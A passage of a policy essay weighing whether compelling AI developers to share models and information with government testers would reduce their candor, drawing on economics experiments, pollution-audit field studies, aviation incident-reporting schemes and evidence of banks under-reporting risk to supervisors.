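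This is a reason for caution about what people in the AI industry predict they would do under a mandate. An executive who warns that a law would end frank conversation is answering a hypothetical question, and people in these experiments overstated their own resentment when the question was hypothetical. However, an engineer on a fixed salary is in some ways closer to the players with a flat fee. She loses no pay if she tells AISI less, so irritation could affect her more than it affects a manager who is responsible for the launch date. (The comparison is loose, because her silence could have real consequences for other people.)

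Who imposes the minimum also matters. Kosfeld and Falk ran a version in which the experimenters, rather than the principal, fixed the minimum of 10. Agents in this version gave more than agents whose principal had chosen the same minimum. Agents objected to the distrust that the principal's decision implied, not to the narrower choice itself.

If Parliament passes a law that covers every frontier developer, an engineer has little reason to take it as an insult from the tester she speaks to each week. She would have more reason if AISI itself decided which companies to compel. The plan to put enforcement in a separate regulator therefore looks safer for candor than ControlAI's plan to give the powers to AISI.

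Other economists let the players reach an informal agreement first. A minimum that bound only the agent still discouraged voluntary effort, but this effect disappeared when the minimum bound both players. A comparable AI law would also put duties on the government, such as a deadline for finishing tests or a penalty for officials who leak.

### Crowding out in real life

A penalty or an order can weaken a motive that people already had, an effect economists call crowding out. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes an experiment in which some Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the small fine as the price of extra childcare. AI developers might likewise treat a small penalty for late safety reports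 as a cost of doing business. If they reacted as the parents did, a government that repealed such a penalty could not count on getting the old relationship back.

A German tax experiment found the opposite. *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2016) studied a local church tax that the authorities had never enforced, so anyone who paid it did so voluntarily. The researchers introduced deterrence for some people and rewards for others, then compared what people paid with what they owed. Many had been paying out of a sense of duty, and neither deterrence nor rewards crowded out that motivation. In one respect this is closer to the AI question than the game or the day-care centres, because it adds enforcement to a voluntary arrangement. The comparison is limited, though, because a church tax bill is a known sum and the authorities can check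 whether someone has paid it.

Katrin Schmelz, one of the researchers who repeated the trust game, surveyed 4,799 people in Germany towards the end of the first COVID-19 lockdown. In *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (2021), she reported that a substantial share supported measures more if they were voluntary than if the state enforced them. This reaction was common for vaccination and a contact-tracing app but rare for masks. People who trusted the government were less likely to react this way. Respondents were only saying what they would do, and judging by her earlier experiments, such answers probably overstate the effect. Still, people objected most to enforcement when a measure put something into their bodies or onto their phones, and a duty to open internal discussions to inspectors is probably more like those measures than like a mask mandate.

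### Auditors in Gujarat

None of these studies measured whether people told an authority the truth about a hazard. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer. Since 1996, a court order there had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, take samples and send the readings to the state's pollution regulator. On paper, the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and it could close a plant that filed no audit and cut off its water and electricity.

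*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the audits were nearly worthless in practice. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. This gap suggests that auditors often skipped the measurements. The regulator believed that the reports were inaccurate and gave most of them only a formal review. Industry went to court to have the scheme abolished, arguing that the regulator didn't follow up on the reports.

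People who make the candor claim could cite this as an example of compulsion producing empty paperwork. But the researchers didn't make the audits voluntary. They kept the legal duty and changed the auditors' incentives. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, of which they randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

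- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these checks earned up to 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

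The researchers also ran unannounced checks at plants under the old system, so they could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups. Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as meeting the standard. Many of these were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut such false readings by 23 percentage points, or 80%.

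Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year also reported more truthfully at the plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions the most. Duflo and colleagues think the plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports. The researchers can't tell which of the new system's four parts had the largest effect, because every plant in it got all four, although non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

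For AI, the experiment is more relevant to testers than to developers. Auditors in Gujarat who wanted to be hired again had a reason to please the plants. Private companies that developers pay to evaluate their models have the same motive, and an institute that tests only by invitation has a weaker form of it. The auditors changed what they reported once the plants could no longer choose or pay them. The regulator could still punish a plant based on an honest report, but that did not prevent truthful reporting as long as the auditors had no reason to fear the consequences for themselves.

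Better incentives for auditors fixed their false readings but gave plants no new reason to volunteer anything, so the plants themselves may have been no more open than before. Auditors scheduled their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could run its filters on the day and turn them off afterwards. Duflo and her co-authors point out that plants under the new system had more reason to try this. About 30% of plants also submitted no audit in a typical year, despite the threat of closure, and the new system made no significant difference to that. Some of these plants had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them.

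### More inspections, or better-chosen ones

The same group of economists ran a second experiment alongside the audits, on the regulator's own inspections. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate for a treatment group of plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. The plants' compliance improved only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose themselves.

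When officials chose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on those they suspected. Half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The researchers modelled the regulator's choices to simulate other policies, and estimated that inspections chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would. That estimate depends on the model, but the researchers measured the weak effect of the extra visits directly in the experiment.

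Lawmakers could make the same mistake by requiring identical tests for every model above a threshold of computing power. AISI would then spend scarce weeks testing models that nobody is worried about, and have less time to follow up a strange result. Lawmakers can avoid this by giving testers a right of access and letting them decide what to test.

But officials' judgement depends on the quality of their information. Duflo and colleagues found that the Gujarat regulator's information about pollution was still poor, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. If a mandate made developers' staff more guarded, government testers would choose their tests less well, which would cancel some of the benefit of guaranteed access. However, testers who can log in and look around at any time depend less on tips from staff.

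### From students and factories to AI developers

Players in the trust game decide alone and anonymously, over sums too small to matter much to them. They also give money rather than information, and the principal sees exactly how much arrives, so an agent who gives less hides nothing. A developer's decision to tell AISI about a dangerous capability involves managers and lawyers as well as the engineer who found it, and a delayed launch could cost the company a great deal. A company's official disclosures are therefore likely to depend far more on what the government might do with a finding than on whether anyone feels distrusted.

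Resentment is more likely to matter in unofficial conversation, where an engineer can stop offering her opinion without breaking a rule or asking a manager. Repeated contact could weaken this effect, because she and the testers have time to learn that neither side means the other harm, which players in a single anonymous round cannot do. It could also strengthen the effect, because if a tester embarrasses her company, she has many later meetings in which to say less. Repeat experiments suggest that the effect is real but modest, but nobody has run the trust game with safety engineers and government testers, so its size in this setting is a guess.

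The Gujarat experiment is more realistic about money and power, but its auditors had an easier job than AI testers would. Two teams with the same equipment should get similar numbers if they measure the same chimney within days of each other, whereas two teams' scores for the same AI model can differ simply because they used different elicitation methods. A law could narrow this uncertainty by requiring developers to hand over the prompts, tools and settings behind each reported score, so that testers could rerun the test. This would catch invented scores, but to catch a half-hearted test, testers would also have to try harder than the developer did.

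The number of firms also matters. Gujarat's regulator oversees about 20,000 plants and has to choose which to visit, whereas government testers deal with a handful of frontier developers and could check results from all of them. But with only five or six companies, a government couldn't learn much from a Gujarat-style experiment that assigned half of them to a mandate and compared the averages. The closest substitute is evidence from industries where reporting rules changed and someone could later check what firms had known.

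## Aviation: safety reports before and after changes in immunity

Since the 1950s, aviation regulators have several times changed the rules on punishing people who report their own mistakes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so a pilot who reports a near miss may be giving the FAA evidence against herself. The rule changes help show whether people keep quiet because a regulator has power over them or because they expect it to use their reports against them.

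### Immunity for near misses

American officials first tried immunity in 1956. The Civil Aeronautics Board promised not to discipline pilots who reported near misses and to keep their names confidential, according to Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008), a blog post that quotes the FAA's official chronology. The Board could still punish a pilot if it learned of a violation another way. It lost interest after about three years because the reports kept showing the same pattern, according to a later FAA notice.

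The FAA began a more generous scheme in January 1968. *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the circular that announced it, said that many incidents seemed to go unreported because people feared enforcement, and that the reports that did arrive sometimes lacked useful detail. The FAA promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near miss, including the other pilot and the controller, even if an investigation showed that they had broken a rule.

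The scheme was supposed to last a year. In December 1968, the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968) called the response "successful" and extended the immunity. A second extension took it to the end of 1971. According to Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), the FAA then ended it because later reports had only confirmed the first year's findings. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) still invited pilots to report and said the agency's response would be positive rather than disciplinary, but it no longer promised immunity.

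Witnesses told Congress in 1979 that reports "fell dramatically" after immunity ended, until there were too few to be useful. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun 1980), a law journal's history of these schemes, repeats the testimony but gives no counts. It also dates the end of immunity to about a year into the scheme, but immunity lasted four years. The witnesses were defending a later immunity scheme that the FAA wanted to cut back, so they had a reason to stress the decline. Reports may well have fallen, but this episode is weak evidence of how much immunity matters.

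### From the FAA to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet descended too early on approach and hit a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, another crew had misread the same chart in the same way, but the weather was clear and they could see the mountain. According to *Early Warning*, a paper on confidential reporting systems, investigators learned of the earlier mistake only after the crash.

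The FAA responded in May 1975 with the Aviation Safety Reporting Program, which invited reports of any hazard in the air traffic system. It again promised immunity, except for accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Most aviation organisations opposed the programme anyway. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, wanted a third party to handle the reports and keep the names in them confidential.

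Eisenbraun traces the distrust partly to the near-miss study. The people who contributed to it believed the FAA had not shared the results with them and had manipulated or omitted some of the data. Their complaint was about how the agency used the information, not about punishment.

The FAA soon asked NASA to take over the system. NASA already studied human error in flying, and it had no power to punish anyone. According to a NASA bulletin, the two agencies agreed that the FAA would pay for the system and grant the immunity, while NASA would set the system's policy and run it. Pilots' and controllers' organisations agreed to recommend it to their members after the FAA accepted some changes, such as leaving airlines' names out of the data.

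The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. Billings, a NASA researcher, recorded that it received 1,464 reports in its first quarter. Its designers had expected 2,000 reports a year, but it soon averaged more than 5,000. According to testimony that Eisenbraun cites, NASA received about ten times as many reports as the FAA had.

The FAA had offered much the same immunity a year earlier, so immunity alone can't explain the increase. The biggest change was that people now reported to NASA, which couldn't punish them. Pilots' organisations also now supported the system, and NASA offered stronger protection for the names of people who reported. The tenfold figure comes from people who wanted to keep the system. Even so, the episode suggests that a promise not to punish does little to encourage reporting if people distrust the agency that makes it.

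It also favours the Commons committee's plan for a separate AI regulator over ControlAI's plan to have AISI both test and regulate. But NASA does not give the FAA the names of people who file reports, whereas AISI would pass technical evidence to the new regulator.

### What happens to a report

A pilot who climbs to 11,000 feet when the controller has cleared her only to 10,000 can report the mistake to ASRS, and so can a controller, mechanic or flight attendant who noticed it. If she wants protection from punishment, she has ten days to file.

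In the mid-1990s, Reynard, then the director of ASRS, described the next steps in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. A lawyer reads the report first. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department with the pilot's name on it, and if it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the National Transportation Safety Board. Neither kind of report has any protection.

The pilot's report describes neither, so it goes to analysts who are experts in her kind of flying. They may call her for more detail. They then detach the strip with her name on it, stamp it with the date and return it to her as proof that she reported. They also remove the names of other people, the airline and the aircraft.

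NASA's analysts may not contact anyone except the pilot about an incident, so ASRS collects unverified testimony. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else could fix it. In one early case, a pilot approaching Las Vegas at night had permission to descend to 3,500 feet, and learned only after asking several times that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. His was the second such report, so NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure.

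Two kinds of immunity protect the pilot:

- Use immunity means that the FAA may not use her report, or anything derived from it, to punish her.
- Transactional immunity applies if the FAA learns of her mistake in another way, for example from radar. The FAA can record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if the mistake was inadvertent, she reported it in time and she has had no other violation in the past five years. The mistake also must not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she is unfit to fly.

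Reynard thought that a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity.

Transactional immunity is valuable to pilots only because the FAA could otherwise punish them, much as in Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting. ASRS is voluntary, but it appeals to pilots partly because the FAA has powers that AISI lacks.

People also file safety reports for reasons other than protection. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, noted in 2018 that about 42% of ASRS reports don't involve broken rules. These reports are the closest to the informal warnings that AI testers want, and people file them even though they gain nothing from the waiver.

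AI testers could not easily keep reports anonymous by removing names, as aviation does. A report about climbing through 10,000 feet on a given day might have come from any of thousands of pilots, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a description of an unreleased model's strange behaviour could easily identify its maker. An AI reporting system would have to rely more on rules about how officials can use a report than on hiding who sent it.

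### The narrower waiver of 1979

At first, a single report to ASRS protected everyone involved in the incident. In March 1979, the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending the waiver of punishment and keeping only the protection of names. He told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but could not pursue another 116 because of the immunity. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also claimed that the FAA learned little from ASRS.

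Pilots and controllers objected strongly. Many thought, wrongly, that the FAA could build cases from their reports. John Burton, the congressman who chaired the hearings, found that about 28% of the lost cases were lost because the FAA had missed a 45-day deadline for asking NASA whether a report existed. In a sample of about 3,300 such enquiries from 1978, only 175 matched a report.

The two sides compromised. From July 1979 the waiver protected only people who had filed a report and had no recent violation. The FAA could also finish its investigation and record a finding. These changes reduced immunity, and critics had warned that people would stop filing reports or write less frank ones.

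Reports kept coming in after the immunity rule changed. By 1997 ASRS was receiving about 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and in recent years it has received roughly 100,000 a year. Part of the growth is little evidence of candor, because air traffic increased and, as Eisenbraun predicted, the new rule gave each person involved in an incident a reason to file a separate report.

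The content of the reports is therefore better evidence than their number. In 1979 a NASA official testified that 70% of reports in the database revealed human error. Reynard put the share at more than 70% in the mid-1990s. By then ASRS had received over 297,000 reports, all but about 17,000 of them after the change. He also found that most reporters described their own mistakes frankly and in detail. Pilots evidently kept admitting errors even though the FAA could now punish more of them, perhaps because it still couldn't use the reports themselves to do so.

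### Why the number of reports can mislead

After the government fired most of the country's air traffic controllers during a strike in 1981, the FAA often cited a fall in near-miss reports as a sign that flying was as safe as before. The Aviation Consumer Action Project, a campaign group, obtained the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many that the agency had never entered in its database. The FAA then raised its count from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984. Near misses had been rising since the strike, according to *Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987), a report by Congress's research service.

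In this case, pilots had told the government about the danger, but officials had failed to record it. Someone counting the reports received might have wrongly concluded that pilots were becoming less candid or that flying was becoming safer.

Automatic records provide a better check. Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, and the FAA used to rely on people to report failures. It then introduced automatic recording at some facilities and stopped punishing people who reported. Recorded failures rose from 1,895 to 4,394 in a year, according to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*. The FAA attributed the rise to better reporting (Bellamy, 2013). If the true number of failures did not change, people had previously reported at most 43% of them.

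Government auditors were not entirely convinced, because errors had also risen at facilities that already had computerised reporting. Since the FAA introduced the machines and the lenient policy together, the figures don't show how much of the increase came from people becoming more open. They do suggest that many failures went unreported under the old system.

### Compulsory reporting without punishment in Denmark

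Reynard, who ran a voluntary reporting system, argued that compulsory systems may collect more reports, but that the reports may be superficial because people doubt how the authorities will use them. He did not compare his system with a compulsory one.

Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers were reluctant to report their mistakes because they could be punished, and because journalists could obtain the reports under freedom of information law. That year, a new law required pilots, controllers and some other aviation staff to report incidents, and made it an offence not to. It also protected them from punishment if they reported within 72 hours, except in cases such as accidents, sabotage and drug or alcohol abuse. Officials who revealed the contents of a report could be punished.

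Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received about 15 reports in the year before the law changed and more than 900 in the first year after.

The law changed several things at once, so the increase doesn't show that a duty to report alone makes people report more. Some of the new reports must have been trivial, since Danish controllers can hardly have made 60 times as many serious mistakes. But if compulsion by itself destroyed openness, reports should not have risen so much under a compulsory system, even one with confidentiality and immunity. The result fits better with the view that the risk of punishment and publicity had kept controllers quiet.

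The European Union later adopted a similar approach. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires aviation staff to report listed types of incident within 72 hours, and their organisation then has another 72 hours to pass the report to the national authority. Each organisation and authority must also run a voluntary channel for anything not on the list. This addresses one of the worries in the candor claim, that people will treat a legal list as all they need to report, although using the channel is optional.

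The regulation protects reports through both channels. Authorities may use them only to improve safety, and employers may not punish staff for honest mistakes that they report. The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct or severe and obvious disregard for a serious risk. National criminal law still applies, so a reporter can't rule out that a prosecutor will become involved.

A comparable AI law could require developers to report certain incidents and test results, and give them a protected way to mention odd behaviour that falls outside the required categories. But the Danish and European rules mainly protect individual employees rather than companies.

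### Schemes for airlines, and the Southwest case

*A Long-Standing, Successful Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Duke, 2001) describes a system that British Airways designed with its pilots' union and had used for more than ten years to collect safety reports from employees. American airlines run similar schemes with the FAA, called Aviation Safety Action Programs. Employees report to a committee with one representative each from the airline, the FAA and usually the union. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA does not penalize the mistake. The programs exclude deliberate violations, crimes and drug or alcohol abuse.

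Airlines can also analyse data from flight recorders to find, for example, an airport where many crews approach too fast. The recorders can capture a problem even if the pilot doesn't notice or report it. Airlines share the combined data with the FAA, which has promised not to use it for enforcement unless it reveals a crime or a deliberate act. A 1996 law lets the FAA withhold voluntarily submitted safety information from the public if disclosure would discourage people from providing it.

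Of these schemes, the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program is the most similar to an AI developer's situation, because the company itself reports its violations. An airline can avoid a fine if it reports a violation before the FAA finds it, the violation was inadvertent and has stopped, and the airline agrees to a lasting fix.

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used this programme to tell the FAA that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. The planes had made almost 60,000 flights since the inspections were due. The FAA supervisor responsible for Southwest's maintenance accepted the disclosure, but the airline flew the planes about 1,450 more times before it finished the inspections. It found cracks in several of the planes.

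The public learned of this in 2008, after two FAA inspectors told Congress that the supervisor had protected the airline. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA office had become too close to Southwest and repeatedly let it disclose violations without making sure it fixed the causes. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

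Southwest told its regulator about a serious violation, but the disclosure did little for passengers as long as nobody grounded the planes. The FAA had ample legal powers and its office was still too gentle, which complicates the Ada Lovelace Institute's worry that a tester without such powers will be too gentle. Regulators can offer leniency in return for disclosure, but they need someone outside the relationship to check that the company has fixed the problem.

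### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Voluntary reporting schemes in aviation supplement compulsory ones. Airlines must report accidents and many kinds of mechanical failure, and a manufacturer can't sell a new airliner until the FAA has certified its design. The FAA can therefore hold back a new airliner, much as some people want government to be able to hold back AI models. Boeing's dealings with the FAA over the 737 MAX show how candid a company can be with such a regulator when the truth might cost it money.

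The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing originally designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, which planes fly at on every take-off and landing. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

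In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. They had concealed the extension of MCAS to low speeds. The group removed MCAS from its report on the plane, so American airlines' manuals and training materials didn't explain it. (A jury later acquitted the only one of the two pilots whom prosecutors charged.)

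Other Boeing employees had told different FAA officials about the extension. Those officials were deciding whether the plane met design standards, while the group that the pilots deceived could have required costly simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per plane if the training was required, according to the House transportation committee's 2020 report. Boeing disclosed the extension to one group and hid it from the other, most likely because of what each could do with the information.

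The committee also described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this. Some of the Boeing employees who knew about the test were authorized to do certification work for the FAA, but they were still on Boeing's payroll. The FAA had the legal power to demand information about MCAS, but its officials did not know about the test and so could not ask about it.

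People who fear a mandate can fairly cite this case as evidence that a regulator's power to hold up a product gives a company a reason to conceal bad news. Boeing's pilots would have had less reason to deceive a purely advisory FAA group, but such a group couldn't have required the training. Leaving disclosure voluntary didn't make Boeing candid either, since it apparently did not volunteer the 2012 result.

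Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Airliner manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can control the plane without a pilot's command, and about failures they expect to have hazardous or catastrophic effects. They must also report relevant new information they discover during certification. A knowing violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

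The law also prohibits managers from improperly pressuring employees who do certification work for the FAA, and it legally protects manufacturers' staff who report safety violations. Congress kept the FAA's power to refuse certification and made it riskier to hide information, whereas ASRS was designed to make reporting safer. For a company with billions of dollars at stake, a $1 million penalty may matter less than the risk that a protected employee will report a violation to the FAA.

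## Banking: what banks told their supervisors, compared with what was true

American bank supervisors can demand almost any document a bank holds, and they spend much of the year talking informally with its managers. If compulsion alone ended frank conversation, bankers should have stopped talking frankly long ago. Banking is also one of the few industries where researchers can check what firms told the government. For example, a bank estimates how likely a borrower is to default within a year, and a year later researchers can see whether the borrower defaulted.

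### How examiners learn about a bank

Every quarter, an American bank files a call report, a standard set of accounts with hundreds of entries. Examiners visit every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks. They read internal documents, review loans and question managers (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013, *Inconsistent Regulators*). They then grade the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. These grades and an overall one make up the bank's CAMELS rating. A poor rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premium and can stop it from merging or opening branches. If examiners find problems, they may accept a written promise to fix them, or their agency may issue a cease-and-desist order or remove senior managers.

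At the largest banks, a team of examiners works on a single bank all year, and some examiners have had desks in its offices. Federal law lets examiners question a bank's officers under oath, and obstructing an examination is a crime. A manager who mentions a weakness in passing is therefore talking to someone who can lower the bank's rating. (Closeness has its own cost. David Beim, a finance professor who reviewed the New York Fed's supervision in 2009, found that its staff had been too deferential to banks before the financial crisis.)

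American law reduces some of the risk of speaking openly by keeping what banks and their supervisors tell each other secret. Examination reports, ratings and letters between a bank and its supervisor are confidential supervisory information. They belong to the supervising agency, and a bank may not publish its rating, even a good one. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies refuse requests for them. The bank examination privilege, which judges developed, also lets an agency keep its opinions and the bank's replies out of other people's lawsuits. The privilege doesn't cover purely factual information, and a judge can override it for a good enough reason.

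A company that shows its lawyers' advice to a supervisor also risks having to show it to opponents in court. It can normally withhold such advice from them, but in most American courts it loses that right if it has voluntarily shown the advice to an outsider, including a government agency. In 2006 Congress made an exception for banks, which can now give their supervisors privileged material, such as lawyers' advice, and still withhold it from everyone else. If a bank's lawyers conclude that a branch misled borrowers, for example, the bank can show their memo to the Federal Reserve without having to show it to the borrowers' lawyers.

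AI developers have no such statute. An American developer that showed CAISI its lawyers' analysis of a dangerous flaw might have to show it to anyone who later sued over the flaw. Courts are less likely to find that a company gave up its privilege if the law forced it to hand over the document, so on this point a developer's lawyers might prefer a mandate to a voluntary agreement. But a rule like the banks' would protect only lawyers' advice. An engineer's note about a strange test result usually isn't privileged, so a plaintiff can demand it from the developer whether or not CAISI has seen it.

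In 1992, a federal appeals court in Washington set out the case for keeping communications between banks and their supervisors secret. The judges reasoned that bank supervision is informal and more or less continuous, and that it works only if bankers answer openly and examiners speak their minds. They thought both would be less candid if outsiders could obtain what they said. This is plausible, but the judges relied on experience and common sense and did not compare banks with and without the protection. Supervisors also have an interest in secrecy, because it hides their own mistakes. American banking does show that informal conversation can survive for decades alongside compulsory access, but it is harder to establish how much bankers leave out.

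### When a bank's own estimate sets its capital requirement

Researchers have learned most about what banks don't tell supervisors by studying capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Regulators require more capital for riskier assets, and banks generally regard capital as expensive. Regulators let large banks use their own models to measure some of their risk, so a bank can hold less capital by reporting lower risk.

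Banks report their trading risk to supervisors as value at risk. A bank with a one-day value at risk of $50 million at the 99% level expects to lose more than $50 million on one trading day in 100. Supervisors count the days when losses exceed the reported figure and call these days exceptions. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) collected these counts for 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013.

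A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should produce an average of 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks averaged slightly fewer, 0.54, but they had almost none before 2007 and 1.52 a quarter from 2007 to 2009, during the financial crisis. Markets were so turbulent in those years that even models built in good faith could have failed. Begley and colleagues therefore accounted for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter. They found that when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, enough to roughly triple the average.

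Riskier trading alone would not explain this, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher value at risk and still exceed it only one day in 100. A bank short of capital might have had a worse model, though. To test this, the researchers used a threshold in the international rules. A bank with up to four exceptions in the past year is in a green zone. At five it enters a yellow zone, where it faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank with four exceptions has a lot to lose from one more, but a bank with five has already paid much of the price. Its model is unlikely to be much worse than that of a bank with four. Yet banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. (With only 16 banks in the study, the exact multiple may not be reliable.)

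Exceptions don't prove that a particular bank was dishonest. American banks had more of them in the second quarter of 2025, when President Trump's tariffs upset the markets, than at any time since 2021. The Federal Reserve made JP Morgan hold billions of dollars more capital as a result, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m in VaR*.

Begley and colleagues found that the link between low capital and exceptions was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, so supervisors got the least reliable figures when they most needed good ones. An AI developer may face a similar temptation just before a launch if a delay would badly hurt its business. Because the banks' figures were still good on average over 12 years, government testers should be wary of trusting a developer just because its past reports on low-stakes models were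 accurate.

### Different estimates for the same borrower

Large loans often come from a group of banks, each of which estimates the borrower's probability of default. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared these estimates and found that banks with less capital reported lower ones. An earlier version, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), covers 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's averaged 69% above it. Estimates from a bank with little capital and one with plenty could differ by as much as a percentage point. For a typical loan, that could change the risk-weighted amount by as much as a third, and the capital requirement is based on that amount.

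The pattern also appeared within individual banks as their capital rose and fell, so it probably doesn't just reflect banks with little capital worrying less about risk. It was strongest for borrowers without publicly traded shares, about which outsiders know less and banks have more room for judgement. Estimates from banks with little capital were also worse at explaining the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that these banks set prices using information they left out of their estimates. The study compares banks' estimates with each other rather than with later defaults, so it can't establish which bank was right about a borrower.

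Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared banks' estimates of loan defaults with actual defaults. From 2007, Germany let banks use their own models to set capital requirements for loans, but supervisors had to approve the models one group of loans at a time. For several years, a bank could therefore have some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others whose requirements didn't, although it estimated the probability of default for both.

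Banks' risk estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the capital requirement, according to Behn, Haselmann and Vig's 2021 working paper. Yet banks' losses on the loans with the lower estimates were similar or higher, and so were the interest rates they charged, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk. If capital requirements had followed actual default rates, banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

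These results fit poorly with the claim that mandatory testing reduces candor. The same banks made both sets of estimates under the same supervisors, but only the estimates that affected capital were biased downward. The banks understated risk where a high estimate would have cost them money. Compulsion alone can't explain the difference, because supervisors had the same legal access to a bank whichever rule applied to a loan.

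The banks don't seem to have gone back and falsified old estimates, since the estimates for existing borrowers didn't change significantly when a group of loans moved to the new rules. The bias was larger in loans issued after the reform, and also larger where the rules gave banks more discretion. The banks may have chosen convenient assumptions without anyone writing down a number they knew to be false.

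AI developers could end up running half-hearted tests in the same way, if their engineers stop improving prompts once a score is comfortably low. Government testers could look for this as the German study did, by comparing a developer's effort on tests that can delay a launch with its effort on tests that can't.

Plosser and Santos note that the rules set no specific penalty for a model that performs badly. A low risk estimate saved a bank capital immediately and might never be penalized, so Kaplow and Shavell's condition for honest reporting did not hold. Banks do face a penalty when losses exceed their trading models' estimates too often, but it comes later, when a bank in trouble may have recovered or raised capital more cheaply. Government testers may therefore need to check a developer's scores soon after receiving them, before the launch that gave the developer a reason to understate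 them.

### Whether gentle examiners learn more

If fear of the examiner makes bankers hide problems, they should disclose more to a gentle examiner. American banking offers a rough test of this, because many small state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners. The law fixes the rotation in advance, so a bank can't choose the gentler examiner when it is in trouble. In a study published in 2014, Agarwal and colleagues followed these banks from 1996 to 2010.

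Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners, making 62% of the downgrades and fewer of the upgrades. The difference was largest for the management grade, which leaves the most room for judgement. After a federal examination, banks reported more overdue and bad loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios than after a state one. These changes were modest, at about 3% to 5% of a bank's usual variation (its standard deviation) for each extra quarter under a federal examiner.

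The banks thus recorded more bad news in their accounts under the tougher examiner. But the examiner may have found the bad loans and insisted that the banks record them, so managers didn't necessarily volunteer more. Some banks also adjusted their accounts shortly before a federal examiner was due. The study is therefore better evidence that strictness improves the official record than that it makes bankers candid.

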